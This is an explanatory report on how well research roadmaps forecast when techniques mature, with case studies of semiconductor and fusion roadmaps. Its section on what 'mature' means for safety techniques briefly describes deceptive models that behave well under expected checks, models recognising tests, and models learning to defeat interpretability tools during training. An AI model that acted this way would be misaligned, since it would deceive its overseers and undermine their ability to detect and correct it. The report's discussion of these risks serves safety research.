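# How reliable are research roadmaps for forecasting when AI safety techniques will mature?

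## What is a research roadmap, and what would make one reliable?

A research roadmap is a published plan that sets out the steps towards a technical goal, usually with dates. Companies, industry associations and governments use roadmaps to decide what to fund and in what order. AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, now has its own roadmaps. Some plans for handling advanced AI rely on techniques that researchers have not finished developing, and whether that is wise depends partly on how accurate the dates in such roadmaps are.

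Phaal (2020), in *Roadmapping for strategy and innovation*, traces the method to Motorola in the 1970s. The company's first published roadmap covered car radios over ten years. Bob Galvin, then its chief executive, defined a roadmap as "an extended look at the future of a chosen field of inquiry", compiled by the people who know the field best. In practice, those people have to agree on where they are, where they want to go, how to get there and by when. The chip industry published the first roadmap for a whole sector in 1992, and a later survey found more than 2,000 public roadmaps in fields from construction to pure science.

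Roadmaps can be useful without being accurate. Phaal reports a common view that drawing up a roadmap matters more than the finished document, because the process gets people talking and agreeing. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, likewise held in *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) that a forecast can succeed without being accurate. That is reasonable for the people who take part, but anyone else who wants to plan around a date needs it to be roughly right, which is what reliability means here.

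### Steps, dependencies and dates

A milestone is one step of a roadmap, stated so that an outsider can tell whether anyone has reached it. For example, "a sensor that detects this chemical in a laboratory" is a milestone, but "better sensors" is too vague to be one. A tech tree is a roadmap drawn as a diagram in which each step requires the steps before it. A tech tree can include dates, but the best-known one for AI interpretability has none.

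In an invented example, a group of plant scientists publishes a plan in 2010 for a handheld device that detects a crop disease, and at the end of 2022 someone checks how the plan turned out.

| Milestone | Requires | Date in the plan | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Find a chemical that infected leaves give off | nothing | 2012 | 2012 |
| B. Build a sensor that detects it in a laboratory | A | 2015 | 2016 |
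| C. Build a pocket-sized reader for the sensor | nothing | 2014 | 2013 |
| D. Diagnose 95 of 100 plants correctly on working farms | B and C | 2018 | not yet |
| E. Make the sensor for under $10 | B | 2025 | 2021 |

A forecast's horizon is the time between when it is made and the date it names, which is two years for the chemical and eight for the farm trial. Slip is how long after its forecast date a milestone arrives, so the sensor slipped by one year and the reader, which arrived a year early, by minus one. The dependencies determine which delays matter. The reader could have arrived a year late without delaying the farm trial, which had to wait for the sensor until 2015 anyway, but a late sensor delays the trial unless someone makes up the time.

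### What a date can mean

The plant scientists' "2018" could be a target date, a forecast date or a conditional forecast. A target date is one that people commit to work towards, whether or not they think they will meet it. A forecast date is one by which the forecaster expects the milestone to be reached, with a stated or implied probability. A conditional forecast holds only if some stated condition is met, such as a level of funding. *Forecasting, planning and goals*, part of an online forecasting textbook from OTexts, criticises businesses for confusing forecasts with goals and for often setting goals without forecasting whether they are realistic.

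Managers may set an early target date on purpose to speed up the work, so a missed target does not show that anyone predicted badly. The work may finish late but still sooner than it would have without the target. To judge whether a target sped up the work, one would have to know how long the work would have taken without it, and usually nobody does. An outsider can still count how often similar past targets were met. This requires a reference class, which is a set of past projects similar enough to a new one that their outcomes can be used to predict how it will go.

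Forecast dates have to be judged as a group, against their probabilities. If the scientists meant that a milestone had an even chance of being reached by 2018, then about half of such milestones should be reached on time. If they meant a 90% chance, reaching only half on time is a poor record. Many roadmaps leave out the probability, so the reader has to guess which standard applies.

A conditional forecast can be tested only if its condition is met. Suppose the scientists wrote "2018, if the ministry pays for twenty staff" and the ministry paid for six. The delay then counts neither for nor against the forecast. Some plans for fusion power tied their dates to budgets in this way. This is legitimate, but a loose condition such as "given sufficient progress" can excuse almost any miss, and anyone planning around the date also needs to know how likely the condition is to be met.

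Scorers sometimes treat conditional forecasts as unconditional ones. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 statements from the 1990s about weapons and equipment expected around 2020. Many had caveats such as "possible, if research on Z goes well", which Kott and Perconti removed, rewriting the statements as flat claims that the technology would exist by 2020. This made the statements easier to score, but it meant that forecasters could be marked wrong because a condition they had stated wasn't met, or get full credit for predicting a technology they had only called possible.

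One roadmap can also contain different kinds of dates, which shouldn't be scored as if they were the same kind of prediction. The 2009 edition of the international chip roadmap (Semiconductor Industry Association, 2018) lists chip dimensions for every year to 2024 and colours each entry. White means that manufacturers already have a workable solution, yellow that they know of one, and red that nobody does. The roadmap describes itself as "not so much a forecasting exercise" as a guide to where research should go. It tells readers to treat red numbers as warnings, not targets, and says that no participating company has committed to any of the dates. But it also says that it is partly self-fulfilling, because companies measure themselves against it, and that its targets can reasonably guide a forecast where a solution is known.

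A roadmap also needs to specify which event its dates refer to. The chip roadmap used the year of production, when a first company has the technology in production and a second follows, typically within three months. Its worked example was a new transistor part with first research papers in 2007 and production in 2019. Either year could be taken as the one in which the technology "arrived".

### Keeping score

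The simplest score is the share of milestones reached by their date. By the end of 2022, four of the plant scientists' milestones had come due, and they had reached two of them on time, the chemical and the reader.

Scoring without a window treats a sensor that arrives one year late the same as a farm trial that never happened, so some scorers allow one. According to Kott and Perconti, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) counted a forecast as a success if the event came within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted date. That allows an error of about seven months for a two-year horizon and almost two and a half years for an eight-year horizon. Under this rule, the plant scientists score three out of four. Allowing more error in longer forecasts seems right for general research planning. It may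 be too lenient for safety techniques, because a method could count as a success even if it arrived two years after the system it was meant to check, when it would be no use.

Average slip is measured in years, which is what a planner wants, but early and late arrivals cancel out. The chemical, the sensor and the reader have an average slip of zero, although two of the three dates were wrong. This matters in real data because Fye and colleagues found that forecasts overestimated the time to an event as often as they underestimated it. It is better to also give the average size of the error, ignoring its direction, which here is eight months.

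A roadmap can get the order of steps right even when its dates are wrong, and the order is useful on its own. If sensors reliably come before farm trials, a working sensor is a sign that the trial is getting closer. One way to score the order is to count how many pairs of milestones arrived in the order planned. In the invented plan, nine of the ten pairs did; the exception was the cheap sensor, which arrived before the farm trial.

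The hardest thing to score is whether the roadmap listed the steps that were needed. Suppose the farm trial failed because damp air interfered with the sensor, and the roadmap had no step for making it work in damp air. Suppose also that farmers' own phones could read the sensor, so the pocket-sized reader was never necessary. That device would still count as a milestone reached early. The committee behind the chip roadmap expected that some of its red numbers would never be reached because a work-around would make them irrelevant.

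All of these scores depend on someone judging whether a milestone was reached, and that judgment can be contentious. Kott and Perconti had ten senior army scientists mark the statements, with partial credit for technologies that had only some of the predicted features. Eight of them marked the statement that a tank, gun or mortar would operate unmanned, and six gave it full credit, one gave 0.7 and one gave zero. Kott and Perconti attributed such difficulties largely to vague wording, which left each expert to decide what the forecaster had meant.

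### Milestones that are still open

The average slip of zero left out the farm trial, because it has no arrival date to compare with the plan. By the end of 2022 the trial was at least four years late. Including that delay raises the average slip to at least one year. Leaving out milestones with no arrival date always makes the roadmap look better, because those are the ones running late.

A count made in 2022 could include the cheap sensor, which was due in 2025, only because it had arrived early, in 2021. If it had still been on course for 2025, or for 2035, the count would have left it out. Averaging only the four milestones that did arrive makes the plan look a year ahead of schedule, even though its main goal was four years overdue.

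Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, analyzes this effect and lists technological milestones among the events it applies to. He simulates a perfect forecaster, who knows the true probability of each of 100,000 events. If the forecasts are scored before all the dates have passed, even these probabilities seem too low, because events that have already happened are over-represented. The bias disappears once the last date has passed. Lehmann then took 2,018 resolved questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Only 35 of them had dates still in the future, but including them raised the frequency of events, relative to the forecasts, by 1.47 percentage points. The bias could be far larger for a roadmap with a dozen milestones, half of them not yet due.

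Lehmann's remedy is to drop every forecast whose date has not yet come, even if the outcome is already known. This excludes the forecast about the cheap sensor but keeps the one about the farm trial, which counts as a miss. He thinks it would be even better for forecasters to give a probability for each year, so that a scorer can check the years that have passed without waiting for the rest. Few roadmaps provide anything like this.

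### Technology readiness levels

Technology readiness levels (TRLs) are a standard way for engineers to describe how mature a technology is. According to the National Academies, NASA introduced them in the 1980s with seven levels, and a 1995 white paper extended the scale to nine. The current scale, abridged from NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*, is as follows.

| TRL | What has happened |
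|---|---|
| 1 | Researchers have observed and reported a basic principle |
| 2 | They have thought of a practical use, still speculative |
| 3 | Experiments and analysis support the critical function |
| 4 | Components work together in a laboratory |
| 5 | Components work in realistic surroundings |
| 6 | A close prototype works under the critical conditions of use |
| 7 | A prototype works in the actual place of use |
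| 8 | The finished system has passed its tests |
| 9 | The finished system has done its job on a real mission |

Each level has an exit criterion, a piece of evidence that must exist before the technology moves up. The criterion is a peer-reviewed publication for level 1 and documented results from a mission for level 9. This makes the scale useful for milestones. Kott and Perconti counted a predicted weapon as having "existed" in 2020 if it had reached level 8. They did not require level 9 because that would have depended on whether a war had broken out.

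The scale fits AI less well. Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026), in *RAIL*, object that the version adapted for AI has no AI-specific criteria for passing a level, and that a rival scale for machine learning requires access to a developer's internal records. They propose a nine-level scale that an outsider can apply from a written description. Even a well-designed scale is hard to apply to safety techniques, because the AI models they must work on keep changing. A technique for checking one model may stop working on the next, which would lower its readiness level, whereas a valve that has passed its tests for a rocket stays qualified for that rocket.

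### What "mature" means for a safety technique

This report focuses on two families of techniques. The first is interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model and not only what it outputs. A researcher might look for the internal signals that correspond to a particular fact, or for the steps the model takes to reach an answer.

Oversight covers the methods people use, often with help from other AI systems, to check what an AI system does and why. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes approval checkpoints, live monitoring, batch review of actions, and AI-assisted checking. Oversight overlaps with interpretability. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes using interpretability to mark the claims a model is least confident in, so that a human checker knows which ones to examine most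 closely.

"Mature" could mean that a technique's inventors have shown in a paper that it works on models and tasks they chose. That is about TRL 3 or 4. Many roadmap milestones in a young field are of this kind, and they are the easiest to reach on time.

It could also mean that the technique works routinely on the newest models when used by people who did not invent it. Some oversight techniques already meet this standard. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) based on 25 expert interviews and a literature review, concludes that existing techniques largely work well on today's systems. Developers monitor what models do, read their written reasoning, and test their behaviour before release. But UK AISI warns that these methods depend on features of current models that may not last, such as reasoning in readable text, and that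 newer methods are not yet mature enough to compensate.

The most demanding meaning is that people can rely on the technique when the model may be deceptive. A deceptive model behaves well in training because it understands the training process and is playing along. Good results on ordinary models do not show whether a technique would catch such a model, which might behave well under the checks it expects. Explaining selected parts of the model is not enough either, because the deception could be in a part that nobody examined. Catching it requires worst-case transparency, the ability to tell whether a property is present *anywhere* in a model.

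No TRL describes this, because the scale's tests assume surroundings that do not adapt to the tester. It is also hard to write an exit criterion for it. Researchers can set traps that give a model a chance to misbehave, but the experts UK AISI interviewed disagree about how much the results mean, and frontier models are getting better at recognising tests. Even a technique that passes can become unreliable through use. If developers reward a model during training whenever an interpretability tool finds nothing wrong, the model may learn to defeat the tool. For this reason, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* treats tools used in this way as untrustworthy for assurance, even though they may be ready to help with training.

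## How accurate were the semiconductor roadmaps?

The US chip industry published its first national roadmap in 1992, with dates up to 2007, and kept revising it for more than two decades. Most of the dates in these roadmaps have now passed. Their forecasts of how small the features on a chip would become were good, but their forecasts of chip size, chip speed and when new manufacturing tools would be ready were poor.

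### How the industry set its dates

The roadmap grew out of a government effort to strengthen the US chip industry. As Spencer and Seidel recount in *International Technology Roadmaps*, nearly 100 people from companies, universities and government met in April 1991 to ask whether US firms could make a one-gigabit memory chip, with features of 0.12 micrometres, by 2000. That was about one generation ahead of existing forecasts. The general view was that the technology could move that fast, but people in the industry questioned whether it would be profitable. The government's advisers then asked the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group, to take over the work. Gordon Moore, then chairman of Intel, led it, and in November 1992 about 200 participants spent three days in Irving, Texas, on a plan that ran to 2007.

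The organisers started from a draft table of overall characteristics for future chips, such as feature size, chip size and cost. Eleven working groups, on subjects such as wiring, packaging and lithography (printing patterns onto silicon), then worked out what their fields would have to achieve for chips to match the table.

Most of the numbers were extrapolations of earlier trends. Moore observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a steady rate, a pattern now called Moore's law. The 1994 roadmap assumed a version of this law in which complexity would quadruple every three years for another 15 years. Many experts doubted this, but according to Spencer and Seidel, the participants kept the trend because they could not agree on how to model a slowdown.

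In 1998 the association invited its counterparts in Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to join, and the plan became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001) had 839 expert contributors. A coordinating committee still drew up the main table first. It chose the numbers partly for business reasons, because the industry wanted to keep up its historical rate of progress, so the dates were partly targets from the start. The committee described this approach as a counterweight to the working groups' tendency to become conservative.

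The ITRS ended in 2016. The Semiconductor Industry Association gave the official reason as "ever-evolving research needs and technology challenges" in *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors Examines Next 15 Years of Chip Innovation* (2016). The organisers had already replaced 17 working groups with seven broader teams for the last edition, according to Semiconductor Digest. The IEEE, a professional body for engineers, took over the work as the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), which starts from what applications need as well as what chipmakers can build.

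### Forecasts and outcomes

The table below compares eleven forecasts with what happened. In the table, a wafer is the silicon disc from which manufacturers cut chips, and the half-pitch is half the distance between the centres of neighbouring lines in the densest wiring on a chip. The half-pitch became the roadmap's main measure of feature size.

The forecasts come from the roadmaps themselves. The outcomes for memory chips come from ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2007), which reports surveys of when manufacturers started production. Most of the other outcomes come from IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2020).

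| Milestone | Roadmap | Planned | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature size of 0.10 micrometres (100 nm) | 1992 | 2007 | Reached about 2003; 65 nm by 2007 |
| Memory chip holding 16 gigabits | 1992 | 2007 | 2 gigabits in 2007 |
| Logic chip of 1,250 mm² | 1992 | 2007 | Dropped by 2001, when the plan was 310 mm² |
| Wafers 300 mm across | 1994 | 2001 | Production began to ramp up in 2001 |
| Memory half-pitch of 65 nm | 2001 | 2007 | 2007 |
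| Better insulating material in transistors ("high-κ") | 2001 | About 2005 | 2007 |
| Transistors with a new shape, such as the FinFET | 2001 | About 2007 | 2011 |
| Clock frequency of 6.7 GHz, rising to 28.8 GHz | 2001 | 2007 and 2016 | Stalled at 4–6 GHz |
| Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, or another successor to optical lithography | 2001 | About 2010 | EUV in volume production in 2019 |
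| Wafers 450 mm across | 2001 | About 2013 | Never in volume production |
| Logic half-pitch of 18 nm | 2005 | 2018 | 2020 |

These rows include some well-known failures and are not a random sample, so the share that came true means little. The differences between kinds of milestone are more informative. Every forecast about feature size came true early, on time or two years late, over horizons of 6 to 15 years. The only other successful forecast was for the 300 mm wafer.

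The outcome dates also depend on what counts as production. In 2001 the committee believed that the industry had reached 250 nm in 1997 and 180 nm in 1999. When it surveyed manufacturers again in 2003 and counted only chips that customers had approved, it put both dates a year later. The table uses the later dates, so any node that arrived ahead of schedule was at least as early as the table shows.

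### Smaller features and smaller chips

By 2007, chip features were about a third smaller than the 1992 roadmap had planned, yet a memory chip held only an eighth of the planned 16 gigabits because the chip itself was much smaller than planned. The roadmap had memory chips growing from 132 to 1,000 square millimetres, but the 2007 chip measured only 93. The technology was still ahead of the plan, since the chip held about 2.3 gigabits per square centimetre, about a third more than the planned 1.7.

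Chip density should have been even higher, because shrinking features from 100 to 65 nm makes a chip 2.4 times as dense if the layout stays the same. But the 1992 roadmap's figures implied a more compact layout than designers ever achieved. The 2001 ITRS was already lowering the planned growth rate of bits per chip because improvements in memory design had slowed.

The errors about chip size and feature size are connected. According to the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2005), memory makers had been quadrupling the number of bits on a chip with every generation, which made the chips larger and eventually uneconomic. To limit the growth in chip size, many companies introduced finer features sooner. A generation, in which features shrink to about 70% of their previous size, had taken three years since the mid-1970s but began to take two or two and a half in the late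 1990s. According to IEEE, demand for faster personal computers also encouraged companies to introduce finer features sooner.

The industry moved steadily ahead of its first plans. The 250 nm generation arrived on schedule in 1998, the 180 nm generation a year early in 2000, and the 130 nm generation two years early in 2002. That last date fell about halfway between the 1991 workshop's ambitious target of 120 nm by 2000 and the 1992 roadmap's more cautious date of 2004.

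Revising the dates did not always improve them. The 1994 roadmap put 130 nm in 2004, and the 1999 edition correctly moved it to 2002. In 2000, impressed by the pace of progress, the committee considered three scenarios, all of which moved 130 nm up to 2001, and based its updated tables on the most aggressive one (ITRS, *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics*, 2000). The 2001 edition kept that date, which was a year too early.

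The industry's lead over the roadmap did not last. After 2004, chip generations went back to taking three years, as the committee had kept predicting. IEEE puts the half-pitch of the most advanced logic chips in 2020 at 18 nm. If half-pitch had started at 350 nm in 1995 and shrunk to 70% of its previous size every three years, as the 1994 roadmap assumed, it would have reached 18 to 20 nm in 2020. This simple trend was almost exactly right after 25 years, although it was off by up to four years in between.

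Forecasts that the trend would end were less accurate. In 1999 the committee warned that by 2005 the industry would reach a "red brick wall" at 100 nm, beyond which nobody knew how to manufacture chips. Manufacturers were making 90 nm chips in 2004. The final ITRS predicted that transistors would stop shrinking by 2021 because shrinking them further would no longer be profitable (*Chip Makers Admit Transistors Are About to Stop Shrinking*, MIT Technology Review, 2016). Four years later, the IEEE's roadmap projected that wiring would keep shrinking until 2028.

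### Why clock speeds stopped rising

A processor's clock frequency is the number of basic steps it performs per second. The 2001 ITRS forecast that clock frequencies would rise from 1.7 GHz in 2001 to 6.7 GHz in 2007, 11.5 GHz in 2010 and 28.8 GHz in 2016. They instead levelled off between 4 and 6 GHz.

The forecast relied on Dennard scaling, a pattern that IBM engineer Robert Dennard and his colleagues described in 1974. The power a transistor uses in switching is roughly proportional to C × V² × f, where C is its capacitance (how much charge it stores at a given voltage), V is the voltage and f is the clock frequency. If engineers shrink every dimension and the voltage to 70%, capacitance falls to 0.7 times its original value and V² to 0.49 times, while the clock can run 1/0.7 times as fast. Each transistor then uses 0.49 times as much power. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area,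 so the chip gets faster without getting hotter.

This works only if the voltage falls as fast as the dimensions. By 2001 it no longer did, because transistors designed for lower voltages leak more current when switched off. The roadmap's design group expected voltage to fall by 20% per generation, not 30%, while the main table had clock frequency quadrupling over the next two generations, or doubling in each. With those numbers, each transistor uses about 0.7 × 0.64 × 2 = 0.9 times as much power as in the previous generation. Since there are twice as many transistors in the same area, the heat per square millimetre rises by about 80% per generation.

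The committee knew about this problem. It wrote in the same edition that the power of fast processors would exceed what their packaging could handle by a factor of 25 within 15 years, and it left chip designers to close the gap. The clock forecast therefore depended on closing that gap, but this condition was in a different chapter, so anyone who read only the table would have missed it.

Designers did not close the gap. IEEE reports that processors reached a practical power limit of 120 to 130 watts in the mid-2000s. Manufacturers then stopped raising the clock frequency and put several processors on each chip instead. By 2013 the roadmap assumed that clock frequency would grow by only 4% a year. Features kept shrinking, so Moore's law outlasted Dennard scaling by many years, even though the two had once seemed to be a single trend.

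### Late tools and the missing wafer

Lithography tools shine light through a patterned mask, and shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. In 2001 the most advanced tools used a wavelength of 193 nm, and the working group expected 157 nm to come next. It thought optical lithography would fail at the 45 nm generation, due in 2010, and that the industry would need a new method by then. The candidates it named were EUV, which uses a wavelength of 13.5 nm, and a method based on electron beams.

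Equipment makers brought no wavelength below 193 nm into production until EUV was ready. An industry consortium began developing EUV in 1997. The main obstacle, according to IEEE, was the light source, which produced only a few watts when economical production needed hundreds. Sources of more than 100 watts reached pilot lines in 2018, and EUV entered volume production in 2019, whereas the roadmap had said that something like it would be necessary in 2010.

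Features kept shrinking anyway, because manufacturers exposed the same layer several times with interlaced patterns, which was expensive but worked. Makers of flash memory stacked cells more than 100 deep, so they didn't need the finest lines. The roadmap was therefore wrong about a step but much less wrong about the result it was meant to achieve. Similarly, planners in 1987 listed X-ray lithography as an option for 350 nm chips, but the industry decided in 1994 to keep using ordinary ultraviolet light for them.

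Volume production on 450 mm wafers did not arrive as forecast. Larger wafers yield more chips for each pass through the factory, and in 2001 the committee expected volume production at 450 mm around 2013, twelve years after the move to 300 mm. It also warned that nobody knew whether the usual way of growing silicon crystals would be affordable at that size. In the 2005 ITRS, the committee used an economic model to bring the date forward to 2012, but said readers should see this less as a forecast than as "a way to induce the working groups to focus" on the technical problems.

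The semiconductor industry's shared roadmap set 2012 as the target for moving to 450 mm wafers, but the target was not enough to make the change happen, and 300 mm remains the standard.

### How node names lost their meaning

Chipmakers call a generation of manufacturing technology a "node" and name it after a length, such as "90 nm". For most of the period from the 1970s to the 1990s, that length roughly matched both the half-pitch of the wiring and the length of the transistor's gate, the part that switches the transistor on and off.

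Gate length and half-pitch diverged in the late 1990s, when manufacturers began shrinking gates faster than wiring to speed up transistor switching. According to IEEE, some companies then named each chip generation after the average of the two lengths, which gave a smaller and more impressive number than the half-pitch. Later, some used the gate length alone. Eventually, companies multiplied the number in the previous name by 0.7, whatever the chip's dimensions.

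The roadmap committee added a label beginning with "hp", for half-pitch, in ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2003) because press announcements were using "node" in different ways. Two years later it dropped "node" and listed each dimension separately.

How accurate a roadmap looks depends greatly on whether chips are scored by their names or their dimensions. In the 2005 edition, the committee forecast a half-pitch of 14 nm in 2020. The chips released that year were called "5 nm", which would put them about three generations ahead of the forecast, or nine years at the planned pace. But their actual half-pitch was 18 nm, which the committee had forecast for 2018, so they were two years behind. In the IEEE's projections, the tightest wiring has the same pitch in 2028, 2031 and 2034, while the industry's names for those generations fall from "1.5" to "0.7".

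Transistor density kept rising even though the node names no longer tracked physical measurements. New materials and the FinFET, whose channel stands up from the chip's surface like a fin, also improved transistors in ways that no single length captures. But a milestone whose name changes on schedule regardless of the measurements cannot be missed, so meeting it is no evidence that the roadmap was accurate. The half-pitch can serve as a test because it can be measured under a microscope.

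### Did the roadmap make itself come true?

A common explanation for the roadmap's success is that the industry followed it, and the committee itself partly accepted this. If chipmakers and their suppliers all prepare for the same year, the forecast may come true because they acted on it.

The way chips are made gives some support to the argument. A chipmaker cannot start a new generation until dozens of separate companies have their machines, chemicals and measuring instruments ready. The 2005 ITRS puts the lead time for early versions of tools and materials at two to three years before first production. A supplier has no customers if it finishes early and loses them to a competitor if it finishes late. A shared date solves this problem, and once most companies are working towards it, each company has a reason to do the same.

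There is also direct evidence that organisations used the roadmap to plan. Spencer and Seidel report that many used it to set their development plans and investment priorities. The US government used it when deciding what chip research to fund, and SEMATECH, the industry's research consortium, adopted it as its strategic plan. These uses all began within three years of the first edition.

One objection is that the trend was older than the roadmap. Memory makers had kept to a three-year cycle since the mid-1970s, almost two decades before the Texas workshop. The first tables extended that trend, and they might have been just as accurate if the participants had never shared them. The pace also changed while the roadmap was in force, from three years per generation to two and back to three, and the existence of a shared plan cannot explain both changes.

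The early arrivals also fit the argument poorly, because if companies had simply followed the plan, 100 nm chips would have appeared in 2007, not around 2003. According to the committee, companies treated its dates as targets to beat because whoever got there first would lead the market. The 2001 ITRS notes that this competition quickly made parts of the roadmap obsolete. So the plan did influence behaviour, but publishing a date could make it either more or less accurate.

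The failed forecasts for clock frequency, EUV and the 450 mm wafer show the limits of coordination most clearly. They appeared in the same document as the half-pitch forecast, and the same companies met to discuss them. Agreeing on a date could help suppliers get ready together when each knew roughly how to do its part, but it could not make a light source a hundred times more powerful, remove heat from a chip or persuade companies to pay for new factories.

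Nobody can measure how much the roadmap contributed, because there was no comparable chip industry without one. It most plausibly helped to sustain an existing trend by reducing the risk that one late supplier would hold up everyone else. That would be an achievement, but it would not show that the roadmap's forecasts were good predictions.

The semiconductor roadmap's record on feature size shows that a rich industry can keep to a schedule for decades when it has a steady trend to follow, a quantity that anyone can measure, and customers who pay for each step. The record is weak evidence of how well experts can predict when a discovery will happen if nobody yet knows how to make it, which is the harder problem for many other roadmaps, including those for AI safety.

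The many entries in the tables provide less evidence than they seem to, because the working groups tied many rows to a few main ones, such as the half-pitch. If a main row moved by a year, the rows that depended on it moved too by default. Hundreds of correct numbers could therefore reflect one correct guess about the half-pitch. Studies that pool forecasts from many fields avoid this problem, though they have others.

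The roadmap entries that depended on new inventions are the most useful for forecasting when a new technique will mature. In 2001 the committee expected high-κ insulators in about four years, but they took six, and transistors like the FinFET in about six years, but they took ten. EUV was due in nine years and took eighteen. These three took between one and a half and two times as long as planned, and the 450 mm wafer never arrived. Four cases are too few to give a general rule, and all four come from an industry that was spending heavily to meet its dates.

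## Why did fusion roadmaps miss their dates?

Chipmakers could extend a trend in products they were already selling, but fusion roadmaps set dates for a kind of power plant that still does not exist. Fusion releases energy when the nuclei of light atoms collide hard enough to merge. The fuel has to reach about 100 million degrees Celsius, and it cools if it touches a solid wall. Most programmes therefore hold it in place with magnetic fields, usually in a doughnut-shaped machine called a tokamak. The main alternative is to crush a tiny pellet of fuel with lasers, so quickly that it fuses before it can fly apart.

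In the 1950s, people in the field expected a demonstration reactor within ten years, according to GAO's *Fusion* (1979), a review by the US Congress's auditors. Seven decades later, nobody has built one. One explanation is that the dates were conditional on funding, and governments never paid for the programmes that the planners described. Another is that fusion was harder than the planners thought, in which case the dates would have slipped even with full funding. A US plan from 1976 can be used to test both explanations because it includes the estimated cost of meeting each date.

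### The 1976 plan and its five paths

ERDA's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) sets out five paths, called Logics, each with its own funding and its own date for a demonstration reactor. This reactor would produce electricity safely, reliably and at a competitive cost, and companies could base commercial plants on it. ERDA, the Energy Research and Development Administration, ran the US fusion programme at the time. Its planners drew up several paths because they reasoned that other people would decide how badly the country needed fusion and how much to spend on it.

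| Path | Funding | Demonstration reactor | Total cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic I | Research at an arbitrary level | Perhaps never | None given |
| Logic II | Grows moderately; new projects wait for money | Early 21st century | $16.2 billion |
| Logic III | Grows with the needs of the programme | Late 1990s; 1998 in the reference case | $15.5 billion |
| Logic IV | Limited, but rarely holds up the work | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
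| Logic V | Meets every reasonable request at once | Around 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Under Logic I, the planners wrote, "a practical fusion power system might never be built". The slower Logic II costs more overall than Logic IV because the laboratories' running costs continue for longer. Logic V is the most expensive because it pays for more large machines.

The planners worked out Logic III in the most detail. The Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR), already on order at Princeton, would start in 1981. A machine to test ignition, the point at which the fusion reaction keeps its own fuel hot, would follow in 1985. An experimental reactor that made more electricity than it used would come in 1991, and the demonstration reactor in 1998.

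The dates depended on technical results as well as money. Before ordering each large machine, officials would grade the physics and the engineering as good, fair or poor, starting with tokamaks in 1979. The reference date of 1998 for the demonstration reactor assumed middling results. Optimistic results moved the date forward to 1995, and pessimistic ones moved it back to 2005. If the results were poor, the planners gave no date and proposed to reconsider in 1982. They also noted that the programme could meet the same dates with less money if it took more risk by ordering the next machine before the previous one had proved as much.

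Few roadmaps state their conditions this clearly. But the planners did not estimate the probability that Congress would choose Logic III or that the physics would turn out well enough. They wrote that they could not quantify how risk differed between the Logics.

### What Congress paid for

For the first few years, funding was close to what ERDA had planned. GAO reports that the government expected to spend $356 million on magnetic fusion in fiscal year 1979. ERDA's planners had budgeted $291 million for that year under Logic II and $430 million under Logic III, in 1978 dollars.

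Congress then wrote the goal into law with the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980, which called for a "$20 billion, 20-year" effort to build a demonstration plant around the end of the century. President Carter signed it that October. Three months later President Reagan took office and declared the energy crisis over, and the government never carried out the Act. This account comes from *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (Dean, 2004). Stephen Dean had chaired the committee behind the 1976 plan, so he was not a neutral observer, but the budget figures support his account.

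Logic III required $686 million in fiscal year 1985, and even Logic II required $415 million. Actual spending peaked at about $450 million a year in the mid-1980s, according to PCAST's *The U.S. Program of Fusion Energy Research and Development* (1995), a review by a panel of the president's science advisers. That was at most about $300 million in 1978 dollars. The United States finished TFTR but built none of the larger machines planned to follow it.

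In 1990, a new federal panel recommended 2025 as the target date for a demonstration plant. It assumed that the annual budget would rise from $318 million in 1990 to $620 million in 1996, and that the country would build a new ignition machine in the early 1990s. Dean reports that neither happened.

In 1995 PCAST still considered 2025 a reasonable goal for a demonstration reactor if annual funding rose from $366 million in 1996 to about $860 million in 2002. The panel did not expect this, so it designed a programme costing $320 million a year. It admitted that this would mean "surrendering any realistic possibility" of meeting the 2025 goal, and urged Congress not to go lower. Congress cut the budget from $365 million in 1995 to $244 million in 1996 and $225 million in 1997. It also ordered the Department of Energy to shut down TFTR and to leave ITER, an international project to build a much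 larger tokamak.

After the cuts, officials turned the energy programme into a science programme and dropped the target date for a demonstration plant. That arrangement lasted almost thirty years. According to Fusion Energy Base, the Department of Energy announced a separate Office of Fusion, outside its science office, in November 2025.

By the strict standard for conditional forecasts, neither the 1998 date nor the 2025 date was tested. PCAST estimates that the US government had spent a total of about $13 billion on fusion energy by 1990, in 1992 dollars, including the decades before the plan. Logic III would have cost around $30 billion in the same dollars. Of ERDA's five paths, Logic I is the closest to what happened, and it had no date.

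The technical record up to the mid-1990s also supports the researchers who blame the budget. Between 1975 and 1995, the fusion power that tokamaks produced rose from 0.1 watt to more than 10 million watts. PCAST compared this favourably with the growth in computer chip performance over the same period. The largest tokamaks behind the rise were all projects from the mid-1970s, when money was plentiful. Dean thinks that if the United States had built the ignition machine proposed in 1990, magnetic fusion would probably have reached ignition by 2004.

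### Would the money have been enough?

The 1976 plan also contains the best evidence against that view, in its cost estimates. ERDA expected to build the ignition machine for $400 million, the experimental power reactor for $800 million and the demonstration reactor for $1.2 billion, all in 1978 dollars. In 1995 the estimate for ITER was $10–13 billion. ITER's designers meant it to ignite its fuel and test the main technologies of a power plant, but not to generate electricity. Even the low estimate was more than $4 billion in 1978 dollars, at least five times what ERDA had allowed for an experimental reactor that would also have generated electricity.

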